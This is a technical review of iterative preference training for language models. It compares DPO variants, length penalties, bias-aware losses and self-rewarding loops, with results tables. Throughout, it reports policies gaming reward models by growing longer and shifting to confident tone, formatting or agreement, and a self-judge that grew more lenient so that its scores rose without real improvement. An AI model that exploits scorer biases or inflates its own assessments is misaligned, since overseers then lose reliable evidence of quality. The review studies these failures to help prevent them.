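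Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising a reward resembles picking among random draws from a normal distribution with noisy feedback, much as in the selection model above. They selected or reweighted responses from one fixed model rather than training a policy, so their results do not show what happens when an update generalises or when a later round samples from a changed policy. They also leave testing with human preferences to future work.

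The theory suggests that a loop with a fixed reward model has a single limit on KL divergence from the starting policy for the whole run. Every round can add to that divergence, but M stays the same, so the limit does too. New comparisons would raise the limit, though only slowly.

### Overrated and underrated responses

The errors discussed so far give a response too high a score. A scorer can also give a good response too low a score. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes these two kinds of error and traces both to comparisons that are too rare in the data.

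Suppose a good response A and a poor response C have true rewards that differ by 1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller will prefer C in 27% of comparisons. Over a hundred comparisons, A clearly wins. But if C appears in only one comparison, there is a 27% chance that the dataset records it as the better response. DPO can then keep lowering its loss by making C more likely relative to A.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can happen even when the best response is well covered. They construct a case with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1, in which DPO loses more than 0.15 of reward with at least 10% probability. The result holds for every value of β.

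The opposite error damages a model that was good to begin with. If the starting policy already favours the best response but the data rarely include it, a single label can by chance mark it as rejected, and training then lowers that response's probability. In a second constructed case, DPO loses more than 0.1 of reward, again with a probability of at least 10%.

Training in rounds may make underrated responses harder to recover. The policy learns to produce them less often, and once it stops, even a better scorer can't correct the error because those responses are no longer sampled. Overrated responses become more common, so a better scorer would have many chances to mark them down later.

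Rashidinejad and Tian propose a remedy called POWER-DL, which has two parts. The first, POWER, replaces the DPO loss. With |w| and |l| as the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in tokens, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β × [ log π(w)/|w| − log π(l)/|l| + 1/|w| − 1/|l| ] ) − ηβ × log π(w)/|w|

The terms inside σ compare the average log-probability per token, with no reference model. The last term, weighted by a small constant η, directly raises the probability of the chosen response. It favours responses that the data cover well, and in the constructed case it keeps the single label for C from dominating the result.

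POWER alone does not protect underrated responses, so the second part, *dynamic labels*, lets the training code lose confidence in a label. Each pair starts with a label L of 1, meaning that the chosen response is certainly better. After each update, L moves a little towards p, the probability that the policy itself currently gives to that preference:

new L = (1 − γ) × L + γ × p

With γ = 0.3 and p = 0.62, L falls from 1 to 0.89. If many similar pairs agree with the label, training raises p quickly and L stays high. If few do, p barely moves, L falls towards p, and the training signal from that pair weakens. The policy therefore stays close to its initial preferences where there is little evidence.

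### Three rounds with and without the remedy

Most of the POWER-DL experiments used a single round, but one used three. That experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts, with a third of the prompts in each round. The last column shows separate runs that used all the prompts in one round.

| Method and benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | One round, all prompts |
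|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, AlpacaEval | 33.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| POWER-DL, AlpacaEval | 33.4 | 41.4 | 43.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| DPO, ArenaHard | 23.0 | 31.6 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 38.4 |
| POWER-DL, ArenaHard | 23.0 | 34.4 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 41.5 |

DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 6.6 points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 0.2 in the third. POWER-DL's rose by 8.0, 2.1 and 3.1, so it was still improving in the third round, when DPO had almost stopped.

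One would expect that pattern if POWER-DL resisted errors that held DPO back, but it does not prove that this happened. Rashidinejad and Tian do not report the reward model's scores for each round, so it is unclear whether DPO was still raising its score while quality stalled or had stopped learning. Two other methods also kept improving slowly on AlpacaEval over the three rounds, and both ended within half a point of DPO.

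Part of POWER-DL's lead over DPO may come from length. The lead was 4.2 points on AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate but 2.4 on the unadjusted one. But dividing by length is not enough by itself to beat DPO. SimPO, a DPO variant that also averages over tokens, ended below DPO on both AlpacaEval (42.0) and ArenaHard (32.6).

The last column shows that, for both methods, one round on all the prompts beat three rounds on a third of the prompts each by about two points on AlpacaEval, and the two approaches were nearly level on ArenaHard. The fresher samples from training in rounds did not improve the results here. The single-round runs could pass over the data up to three times and had carefully tuned settings, which may account for some of the difference.

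A more serious limit is that POWER-DL targets chance errors from sampling, while systematic errors are the larger concern in a loop with an automatic scorer. A reward model that always overrates a confident tone produces thousands of labels that agree with one another. With dynamic labels, this agreement would count as strong evidence, and the policy would learn the tone. Rashidinejad and Tian leave the combination of sampling errors and a systematically wrong reward to future work.

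### What a larger β can do

The simplest safeguard is to raise β, which holds the policy closer to its reference. In the example with padded answers, tripling β would make the padded share rise to 58%, 66% and 73% over three rounds instead of 73%, 88% and 95%, so three rounds would end where one round at the original β does. In this idealised calculation, a developer who moves the reference every round could keep the total restraint the same as in that single round by multiplying β by the planned number of rounds.

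Raising β makes the policy change more slowly but does not separate quality from scoring errors. The whole score is divided by β, so real advantages shrink along with false ones.

Gao and colleagues found similar evidence in their PPO experiments. They varied the penalty on KL divergence and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against distance, which has the same effect as stopping training early. It also widened the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward, so they set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They caution that the penalty's effect may be sensitive to the training settings.

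A high β can also discourage good policies. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that a policy far from the starting model may be a good one if the data cover it well, but the penalty on distance applies regardless. They also prove that DPO can fail at every β, so a small divergence does not guarantee a good policy either.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that a high β in offline training makes later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with offline DPO at β values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, then continued online against a group of small reward models while checking accuracy on school mathematics. Their measure of hacking damage rose with β from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. The evidence is weak. They tested only three settings, and their measure divides each reward by its initial value, which makes it unstable when that value is near zero.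 At the lowest β, the gap used to calculate the measure swung to about minus three million. They propose that a high β worsens hacking by narrowing the range of the policy's responses, but entropy, a measure of that range, was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three cases. The proof in the paper's appendix shows entropy rising with β, which contradicts this explanation. The online penalty also increased with β, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of offline training.

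## Why responses grow longer, and what holds length down

A preference for long answers is the scoring error that training loops exploit most visibly. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put a 7B chat model through three rounds of DPO, and its average answer grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600. Scorers tend to favour long answers, the DPO reward is summed over tokens, and each round trains on the longer answers from the previous round. The available experiments suggest that the scorer determines whether answers get longer or shorter, and that repeated rounds amplify the change. The effect of summing over tokens is less certain.

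### Scorers that favour long answers

People choose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured this in MultiPref, a public dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators on 10,461 pairs. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. Chosen responses are also longer on average in older datasets. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, report averages of 79.6 tokens for chosen responses and 75.7 for rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries.

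A reward model trained on such comparisons can learn the same preference. Liu and colleagues sampled several answers from their finished model and kept the one their reward model scored highest. Without further training, average length rose from 2,045 characters with one sample to 2,259 with eight and 2,340 with 64. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval also rose, from 50.5% to 58.7% and 61.6%, so some of the extra text may have been useful.

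Preference labels cannot show how much of annotators' preference for long answers is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the same votes are equally consistent with long answers being better and with every annotator being biased towards them by the same amount. If the true reward of a long answer goes up by some amount and every annotator's bias goes down by that amount, the predicted probability of every vote stays the same. A developer who wants to remove length bias therefore has to decide how much of the preference for length counts as bias.

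### A reward that adds up over tokens

The implicit reward in DPO is β log(π/πref). A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so the logarithm is a sum:

implicit reward = β × (sum over all tokens of log(π/πref) for that token)

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.02 on average. With β = 0.1, a 200-token response has an implicit reward of 0.4 and a 400-token response has 0.8, even if the second half adds nothing. On the policy's own responses, the average implicit reward is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative, so implicit reward will tend to rise with length.

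Park and colleagues found this pattern in 2.8-billion-parameter models they trained with offline DPO on the dialogue and summary data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the datasets, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the policies' own answers. Those answers were about twice as long on average as the dataset responses, and a smaller β made them longer. The policies went far beyond the length preference in the labels, in which chosen responses were only 5–8% longer than rejected ones.

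Park and colleagues attribute this to the implicit reward behaving differently on text unlike its training data. The sum over tokens could explain part of the correlation more simply, but a correlation does not prove that the sum makes answers longer. SamPO, a 2024 method, can be used to test the idea because it computes the DPO margin from equal numbers of tokens in the two responses. If unequal sums were the main cause, SamPO should shorten the answers. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, a 0.5B model averaged 421 tokens with SamPO and 385 with ordinary DPO. An 8B model averaged 383 with SamPO and 378 with DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

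### Longer answers as the next round's data

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the training responses from that of the labels. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one round on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, changing either the responses or the labels each time. With responses from other models and labels from GPT-4, the trained model's answers averaged 1,664 characters. When PairRM, an open ranking model, labelled the same responses, the average was 1,623. When the policy wrote the responses itself and PairRM still labelled them, the average rose 35% to 2,198, and the length-controlled win rate improved from 20.8% to 23.7%.

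Responses from a single policy are very similar. Shen and colleagues measured the similarity between chosen and rejected responses at 0.86 for the policy's own pairs and 0.64 for the UltraFeedback pairs, where 1 means identical. They suspect that DPO separates such similar responses too aggressively, which makes the answers longer and less informative. Another possible reason follows from the selection model in the previous section. If the responses barely differ in quality, even a mild preference for length can decide which one the scorer ranks first.

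Each later round repeats this selection on responses that are already longer. In the unpenalised run of Liu and colleagues, the average length grew from 2,058 characters after the first round to about 5,600 after the third, a factor of about 1.65 per round. The factor could stay steady if the spread of lengths widens along with the average. For example, the longest of several answers might exceed the average by 100 tokens when the average is 500, and by 200 when it is 1,000. At the same rate, a fourth round would bring the average above 9,000 characters, and every extra token adds computation to sampling and scoring.

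The first round in that study is not part of the pattern because its training responses came from an existing dataset. Answers still grew by half in that round, so they can grow longer without fresh sampling. However, fresh sampling lets the scorer pick the longest answers repeatedly.

### Growth in chat, collapse in mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses generally grew longer during training in their chat runs, which used a reward model. They attribute this to the reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher. In their main math runs, where a program checked only the final answer, average length stayed stable.

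Both kinds of run used the DPO loss, which sums over tokens, and both trained on fresh samples. If either the loss or the fresh samples were enough to make answers longer, the mathematics answers should have grown too. The comparison therefore suggests that the scorer caused the growth, but not conclusively, because the prompts, β and several other settings also differed.

In some mathematics runs, the answers became very short and the validation reward fell. This was more likely when Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed instead of updating it with the sampling model, and when they sped up training. They suspect it happened because the distribution of response lengths had one peak at very short responses and another at very long ones, so the policy could shift much of its probability from one peak to the other. This complicates the advice to keep the reference fixed, since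 a fixed reference stopped the drift in the earlier example with padded answers.

### Three rounds with a length penalty

The method that Liu and colleagues tested, iterative length-regularised DPO or *iLR-DPO*, adds a price per token to the loss. Park and colleagues had derived this loss for offline training by subtracting α for every token from the reward in the usual objective:

average of (reward − α × length) − β × KL(π, πref)

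With this objective, the same derivation that produced the DPO loss leads to

loss = −log σ(β × pm + α × lm)

The *preference margin*, pm, is the difference between the two log-ratios in ordinary DPO. The *length margin*, lm, is the chosen response's length minus the rejected response's length.

When the chosen response is longer, the formula adds α × lm, which makes the loss smaller. The pair then changes the policy less, as if it were mostly learnt already. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.02. At the start of an update, pm is zero. If the chosen response is 150 tokens longer, the sum inside σ is 3 and the pair's gradient weight is 1 − σ(3), or 0.05. If it is 150 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.95. In ordinary DPO both pairs would start at 0.5.

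Training started from OpenChat 3.5, a 7B chat model. The first round used the two top-ranked responses to each prompt in Nectar, a dataset ranked by GPT-4. It applied no length penalty, because the leading models on AlpacaEval wrote longer answers than OpenChat did. In the second and third rounds, the latest model, which also served as the reference, generated two responses to each prompt. A 34B reward model trained on Nectar labelled them, and the loss included the length penalty. In the idealised calculation, updating the reference each round compounds both the penalty and the score, so a penalty large enough to balance the scorer's bias toward length in one round also balances it over several.

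| Training | Characters | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | ArenaHard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | about 2,060 | 30.4 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The unpenalised model's raw win rate is 7.3 points higher than the penalised model's, but its length-controlled win rate is 5.0 points lower. One sentence in the paper appears to give the unpenalised model's length-controlled win rate as 12%, but 12 points is the gap between its raw and length-controlled win rates. Liu and colleagues say the unpenalised model's long answers contain meaningless repetition and overly complex reasoning.

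The other benchmarks support the penalty but not the paper's claim to have brought a 7B model to "GPT-4 level". That claim is based on AlpacaEval, where a 50% win rate means parity with a version of GPT-4. On ArenaHard, the penalised model's win rate was 20.7%, which is far from parity and slightly lower than the score after a single round of DPO. On MT-Bench, which has 80 questions scored out of 10, only the penalised model improved on the starting model.

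Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.0% to 65.8% even with the penalty. It rose to 73.7% after the first round, then dropped to 66.4% in the second, when training began using both the penalty and the reward model's labels. Liu and colleagues give no GSM8K score for the unpenalised model, so their results don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the labels. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat prompts with a reward model and no length penalty, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, so optimising for a chat reward can damage mathematical performance even without a length penalty.

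Among other benchmarks, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 52.5 to 57.6, while the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 82.8 to 78.3.

The offline experiments of Park and colleagues suggest that a length penalty can also keep a model improving for longer. On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked there. Further training increased only the length and the KL divergence. With the penalty, the win rate kept rising over two epochs and ended higher, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. The penalised model's lead is more convincing because GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, tends to favour long answers.

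### Choosing the size of the penalty

The right length penalty, α, depends on how strongly the labels favour length. Ferrara and colleagues used Park and colleagues' loss to train on MultiPref for a single round with human labels. Ordinary DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens for a 0.5B model and 68 tokens for an 8B model. Setting α to 0.005 removed 77% and 89% of that growth, respectively. With α = 0.02, the value that worked for Liu and colleagues, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the length of the reference model's.

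A rough calculation shows why. Suppose every pair differs by 150 tokens and the longer response wins 73% of the time, as it did for the much longer responses in MultiPref. With α = 0.02, each pair that favours length has a weight of 0.05 and each pair that favours brevity has a weight of 0.95. The total weights are 0.73 × 0.05, or 0.04, for length and 0.27 × 0.95, or 0.26, for brevity, so training starts with a strong push towards short answers. With α = 0.005, the weights are 0.32 and 0.68 and the totals are 0.23 and 0.18. This leaves a slight push towards long answers, consistent with the slight growth in the experiment.

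By the same calculation, α = 0.02 balances the pushes toward longer and shorter responses only if the longer response wins 95% of pairs that differ by 150 tokens, or 73% of pairs that differ by 50. A reward model that strongly favours length might well produce win rates that high. A developer could check before each round, without any training, by counting how often the longer response wins. However, a length penalty set from that count would also remove any preference for length that reflects real quality.

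Even α = 0.005 may have overcorrected for length. Ferrara and colleagues compared how well each policy's implicit reward predicted human labels on pairs whose responses differed greatly in length and on other pairs. A policy that has learned to prefer longer responses should do better on the first group. With the 0.5B model, DPO did 13 percentage points better on that group without the penalty and 4 points worse with it, which they interpret as a new preference for the shorter response.

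Their own method, *BA-DPO*, learns the size of the correction during training. It labels each response as long or not long. The loss becomes −log σ(β × pm + θ) when only the chosen response is long, with −θ in place of θ when only the rejected one is. The parameter θ represents the annotators' bias and is trained together with the policy. It settled at about 0.8 for the 0.5B model and 0.7 for the 8B model. BA-DPO removed only about half of the growth in length, but the difference in predictive accuracy fell to between 0 and 5 points. The method has not been tested in an iterative loop, where the labels would change from round to round.

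### AIPO's correction through the reference model

Shen and colleagues changed the DPO loss without mentioning length in it. They first wrote the loss in terms of two quantities. One, s, is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy. The other, s_ref, is the same difference under the reference model. Ordinary DPO uses s − s_ref, and their version uses

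loss = −log σ(β × (s − (1 + α) × s_ref)) − (λ/|w|) × log π(w|x)

The α here is a different constant from the per-token length penalty. If the reference model already gives the chosen response a higher probability, s_ref is positive, and adding α × s_ref raises the margin the loss requires. If the reference model disagrees with the scorer, s_ref is negative, and the required margin falls. Pairs on which the two disagree therefore change the policy less. The last term directly raises the probability of the chosen response w, because the first term lowered the probability of both responses.

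The change affects length because each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so long responses have lower log-probabilities. The reference model therefore usually assigns the longer response a lower probability, even when the scorer picks it. The correlation between s_ref and the difference in length was −0.47, which makes the first term a partial length penalty. The last term may add to the effect because it divides by response length, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that a similar term raised the probability of shorter responses more.

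The first term has a much weaker effect than iLR-DPO. The policy's own responses had an average log-probability of −0.27 per token, so 150 extra tokens lower a response's log-probability by about 40. The table shows the gradient weight of a pair under each loss at the start of training. The weights are calculated without AIPO's last term and on the assumption that BA-DPO treats the longer response as long.

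| Loss | Chosen response 150 tokens longer | Chosen response 150 tokens shorter |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AIPO, α = 0.05, β = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Price per token, α = 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| BA-DPO, θ = 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| iLR-DPO, α = 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In repeated training rounds with Mistral Nemo, a 12B model, AIPO scored better than DPO at the same response length. Shen and colleagues also compared it with SPPO, another iterative method, on three smaller models. Lengths are again in characters, and win rates are length-controlled.

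| Starting model | SPPO win rate | SPPO length | AIPO win rate | AIPO length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28.5 | 2,163 | 29.6 | 2,423 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.8 | 2,066 | 46.2 | 1,977 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.3 | 1,803 | 57.1 | 1,986 |

AIPO won in all three comparisons, but its answers were 10–12% longer in two of them. Mistral-7B had the smallest gain in quality and the largest increase in length. Shen and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the highest ArenaHard win rate in each case, which may have favoured longer answers. They also observed that stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length, although the training data and method mattered too.

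### Averages, rewards, pairs and checkpoints

SimPO removes the sum over tokens altogether. It replaces each response's implicit reward with its average log-probability per token and drops the reference model:

loss = −log σ( β × log π(w|x)/|w| − β × log π(l|x)/|l| − γ )

The constant γ sets the margin by which the chosen response should lead. SimPO averages over tokens, so a response doesn't gain from having more of them. In the loop that Shen and colleagues ran, SimPO's win rate rose quickly, but its answers still became much longer than those of the other methods. Together with the SamPO result, this is fairly strong evidence that summing over tokens is not the main cause of the growth in length. Averaging changes how the loss measures a response but not the labels, so the policy can still learn to write at length if the scorer keeps choosing the longer response.

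Lanchantin and colleagues found that training became less stable when they divided the GRPO loss by response length. They point out that the division shrinks the gradients from long responses, which could bias the policy towards short ones.

A developer can instead subtract a penalty per token from the reward before training. Even a small penalty changes every GRPO update, but it affects DPO only if it changes which responses the code picks. If the four answers about the sea, with scores of 2.1, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4, have 600, 300, 250 and 200 tokens, a penalty of 0.2 per 100 tokens changes the scores to 0.9, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.8, and the training pair stays the same. With a penalty of 0.5 per 100 tokens, the scores become −0.9, −0.3, −0.95 and −1.4, and the 300-token answer becomes the chosen one.

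A length margin in the loss changes how much each pair counts, but the update still favours whichever response the scorer ranked higher. If the longer response won every pair, the margin would slow the growth in length but not reverse it. Changing the reward or the pairs is therefore the stronger remedy when a scorer almost always ranks longer responses higher, while a margin is easier to apply when the labels are mixed.

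Developers can also build the correction into the reward model. ODIN, a two-headed reward model from 2024, has one output for length and another for the rest of the preference, and policy training uses only the second. This avoids a hand-set length penalty, but it depends on the two outputs separating length from useful content. A simpler method is to account for length when selecting pairs, by taking the shortest of the responses with nearly equal scores as the chosen one. The next section, on models that label their own responses, returns to this rule. Shen and colleagues list length-aware selection among the remedies they did not explore.

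The easiest remedy is to choose a checkpoint after training. Lanchantin and colleagues let the chat answers grow, then chose the checkpoint with the highest length-normalised reward on 470 held-out prompts. They preferred this to a penalty because it was simpler, and found that the choice generalised well to their benchmarks. This method requires no change to the training loop, but it can only select from the policies that the run produced. With more rounds, each later round would still start from answers that had already grown.

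### When the pressure moves to another bias

A remedy that shortens answers may cause the policy to exploit something else. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this is a general problem. Features such as length, confident tone and flattery are correlated with one another and with quality, so if a developer removes the reward for one, a policy can still raise its score through the others.

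They tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was an 8B reward model's score minus λ for every 100 tokens. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each and 600 steps per run.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
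| Accuracy on TriviaQA (factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence carries no information about correctness. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage, though it is less clear how. Lamparth and colleagues note that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score more confident wording higher. But stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. The penalty may also have removed text that helped the model reach a correct answer, which would be ordinary overcorrection. Their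 definition of substitution includes any harmful change that occurs while another unwanted feature changes, so it does not separate these explanations. The experiment also covered only one round of GRPO training on a small model.

Ferrara and colleagues found a similar shift with DPO. At α = 0.02, when answers collapsed to 138 tokens, the share that used Markdown formatting rose to 70%, from 62% with ordinary DPO and 58% in the reference model. The annotators favoured formatting about as strongly as length, so it was an obvious alternative once length was penalised. At α = 0.005, the share was 63%, not clearly different from ordinary DPO, so the size of the penalty may matter as much as its presence.

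Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length bias by using corrected reward models to pick the best of several answers. One correction lowered the average correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04, measured across all prompts. However, a DPO loop compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that matters for training. Within prompts, the four strongest of the five reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and for three of them this bias was larger than their original length bias, whichever direction that had been. On GSM8K, all five tended to give longer answers higher scores after the correction. The length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and improved in two others.

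These failures fit a theorem in the paper. Lamparth and colleagues hold the reward model, the correction and the test data fixed, and construct four different starting policies. After training, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but picks up another bias, one replaces its length bias with another bias and gains no quality, and one gets worse through overcorrection. Every score computed on the fixed test data is identical in the four cases, even if the tester knows the true rewards, so telling the cases apart requires outputs from the trained policies.

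Few developers have collected that evidence. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training and found that true quality fell in at least one setting in five of them. Another twelve reported that the trained policy improved but did not track enough other biases to rule out substitution. The other thirteen did not measure the trained policy's quality at all, and none of the 30 measured the policy's confidence after the correction.

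Flattery is another candidate, because it too is linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to have behaved badly. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could reward agreement. In the GRPO runs, however, the rate at which models gave in to the user did not change significantly.

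To catch such shifts, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies, with either best-of-n selection or a short training run, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery along with accuracy. In a loop, the test needs repeating each round because the starting policy has changed and its samples already contain any bias the last correction introduced.

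## When the model labels its own responses

When a policy grades its own responses, the developer doesn't need a separate scorer or have to pay annotators for labels, and the grading might improve along with the policy. But the grading shares the policy's errors, so a policy that has learnt something false may write the falsehood and then mark it as correct. Every update also changes how the policy grades, so scores can rise because the responses are better, the grading is more lenient, or both.

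Self-labelling can help a policy use what it already knows, but it brings in no new evidence about what people prefer.

### Grading by prompt or by log-ratio

A developer can prompt the policy to judge its own responses. The prompt contains the question, a response and the marking criteria, and the policy writes a short justification followed by a score. This works with any model that follows instructions well enough, but responses often get the same score when scores are whole numbers, and writing the justifications takes computing time.

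Alternatively, the code can calculate the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy, β log(π/πref), without prompting the policy to judge anything. Suppose β is 0.1. Response A has a log-probability of −104 under the reference model and −100 under the policy, so its reward is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Response B's log-probabilities are −91 and −90, so its reward is 0.1. The policy is far more likely to write B, but A gets the higher reward because training raised its probability by a larger factor.

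An implicit reward is a continuous number, so ties are rare. Scoring also needs only one pass through the reference model, because the sampling software can record the policy's log-probabilities as it generates. That pass takes about as much computation as scoring with a reward model of the same size. However, the policy must first go through DPO on preference labels from another source.

### Two self-labelled rounds at 70 billion parameters

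In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the prompted version. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples whose scores agreed with human rankings. The resulting model wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times on a five-point scale. They averaged the grades, paired the best response with the worst, and discarded ties. They then trained the next model on these pairs with DPO.

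| Training stage | AlpacaEval win rate, raw | Average length in characters | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| First self-labelled round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Second self-labelled round | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is supervised fine-tuning on human data, so only two used the model's own labels. Over those two rounds, the win rate doubled and the answers became 2.3 times as long. Without a length-controlled win rate, we can't tell how much of the gain reflects better content. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models when they compared answers to 50 prompts blind, but people favour long answers too.

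The judge's accuracy rose by three points without further grading examples. That is encouraging, but the test used human-written responses from the Open Assistant dataset, so it did not measure how well the judge graded the policy's own answers, which had changed a great deal.

However, Yuan and colleagues found no improvement on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logical reasoning prompts, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to address this weakness by having the policy judge individual reasoning steps, because a single grade for a whole solution gives little information about where it went wrong.

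Yuan and colleagues also brought outside judgement into the loop by using Claude 2, another developer's model, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop each DPO run. They expected the improvement to level off eventually and left open whether reward hacking could occur in such a loop.

### Training the judge and choosing shorter winners

In the original method, DPO trains the policy to answer but not to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. The same model also acts as a *meta-judge* that compares two of its own judgements of the same response.

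For each prompt, the policy writes seven responses and grades each one 11 times. The code picks the response whose grades vary most, and the meta-judge compares the 11 judgements of that response in pairs, in both orders. The code uses these comparisons to rank the judgements and pairs the best with the worst as a preference pair. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs of judgements along with the usual pairs of responses.

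This takes a lot of computation, even though there are no labels to buy. Each prompt requires 77 judgements. At 100 tokens each, they come to 7,700 generated tokens, more than twice as many as seven 500-token responses.

To limit length, the method treats responses with nearly equal scores as equally good. The top and bottom tiers each span a fixed fraction ρ of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The method chooses the shortest response in the top tier and rejects the longest in the bottom tier.

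The four answers about the sea have scores of 2.1, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4 and lengths of 600, 300, 250 and 200 tokens. The scores span 2.5, so with ρ = 0.4 each tier is 1.0 wide. The top tier includes 2.1 and 1.2, and the bottom tier includes 0.3 and −0.4. The rule therefore pairs the 300-token answer with the 250-token one, whereas ordinary selection would pair the 600-token answer with the 200-token one. This reduces the difference in length from 400 tokens to 50, but also the difference in score from 2.5 to 0.9.

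The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on grading examples from Yuan and colleagues, and used 5,000 prompts per round. The Self-Rewarding runs in the table used the same length rule but did not train the judge. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| After round | Self-Rewarding, AlpacaEval | Meta-Rewarding, AlpacaEval | Self-Rewarding, ArenaHard | Meta-Rewarding, ArenaHard |
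|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 27.3 | 29.1 |

The initial fine-tuning accounts for 2.6 points of Meta-Rewarding's headline gain, from 22.9% to 39.4%. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout, so length does not explain the improvement. Without the length rule in the fourth round, answers would have averaged 2,212 characters instead of 2,003.

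Self-Rewarding almost stopped improving in the fourth round, while Meta-Rewarding gained another four points on AlpacaEval. On ArenaHard, the final difference between them is within the margin of error.

Better judging probably did not cause the lead. On 170 pairs of responses labelled by GPT-4, the starting Llama model agreed with 56.0% of the labels and the final Meta-Rewarding model with 57.4%, a difference well within the noise for so few pairs. In a second test, each model picked the best and worst of seven responses, and GPT-4 checked the choice. Meta-Rewarding was ahead in the early rounds, but by the fourth both methods agreed with GPT-4 about 64% of the time.

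Using an outside scorer can give worse results than self-judging. When *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* replaced the self-judge with a 34B reward model for one round, the win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% with the self-judge. The paper suggests the reward model's preference for long answers as a possible reason.

### How the self-judge drifted

Training the judge on its own preferences made it more lenient. The meta-judge chose the judgement with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second, so training taught the judge to give high scores almost regardless of the response. When two judgements gave the same score, the rate at which the meta-judge chose the first one also rose, from 48% to 88%.

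The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of training. The starting model wrote all the responses in this test, so better answers cannot explain the rise. A developer who tracked only the self-assigned score would have seen it rise steadily even if the policy had not improved.

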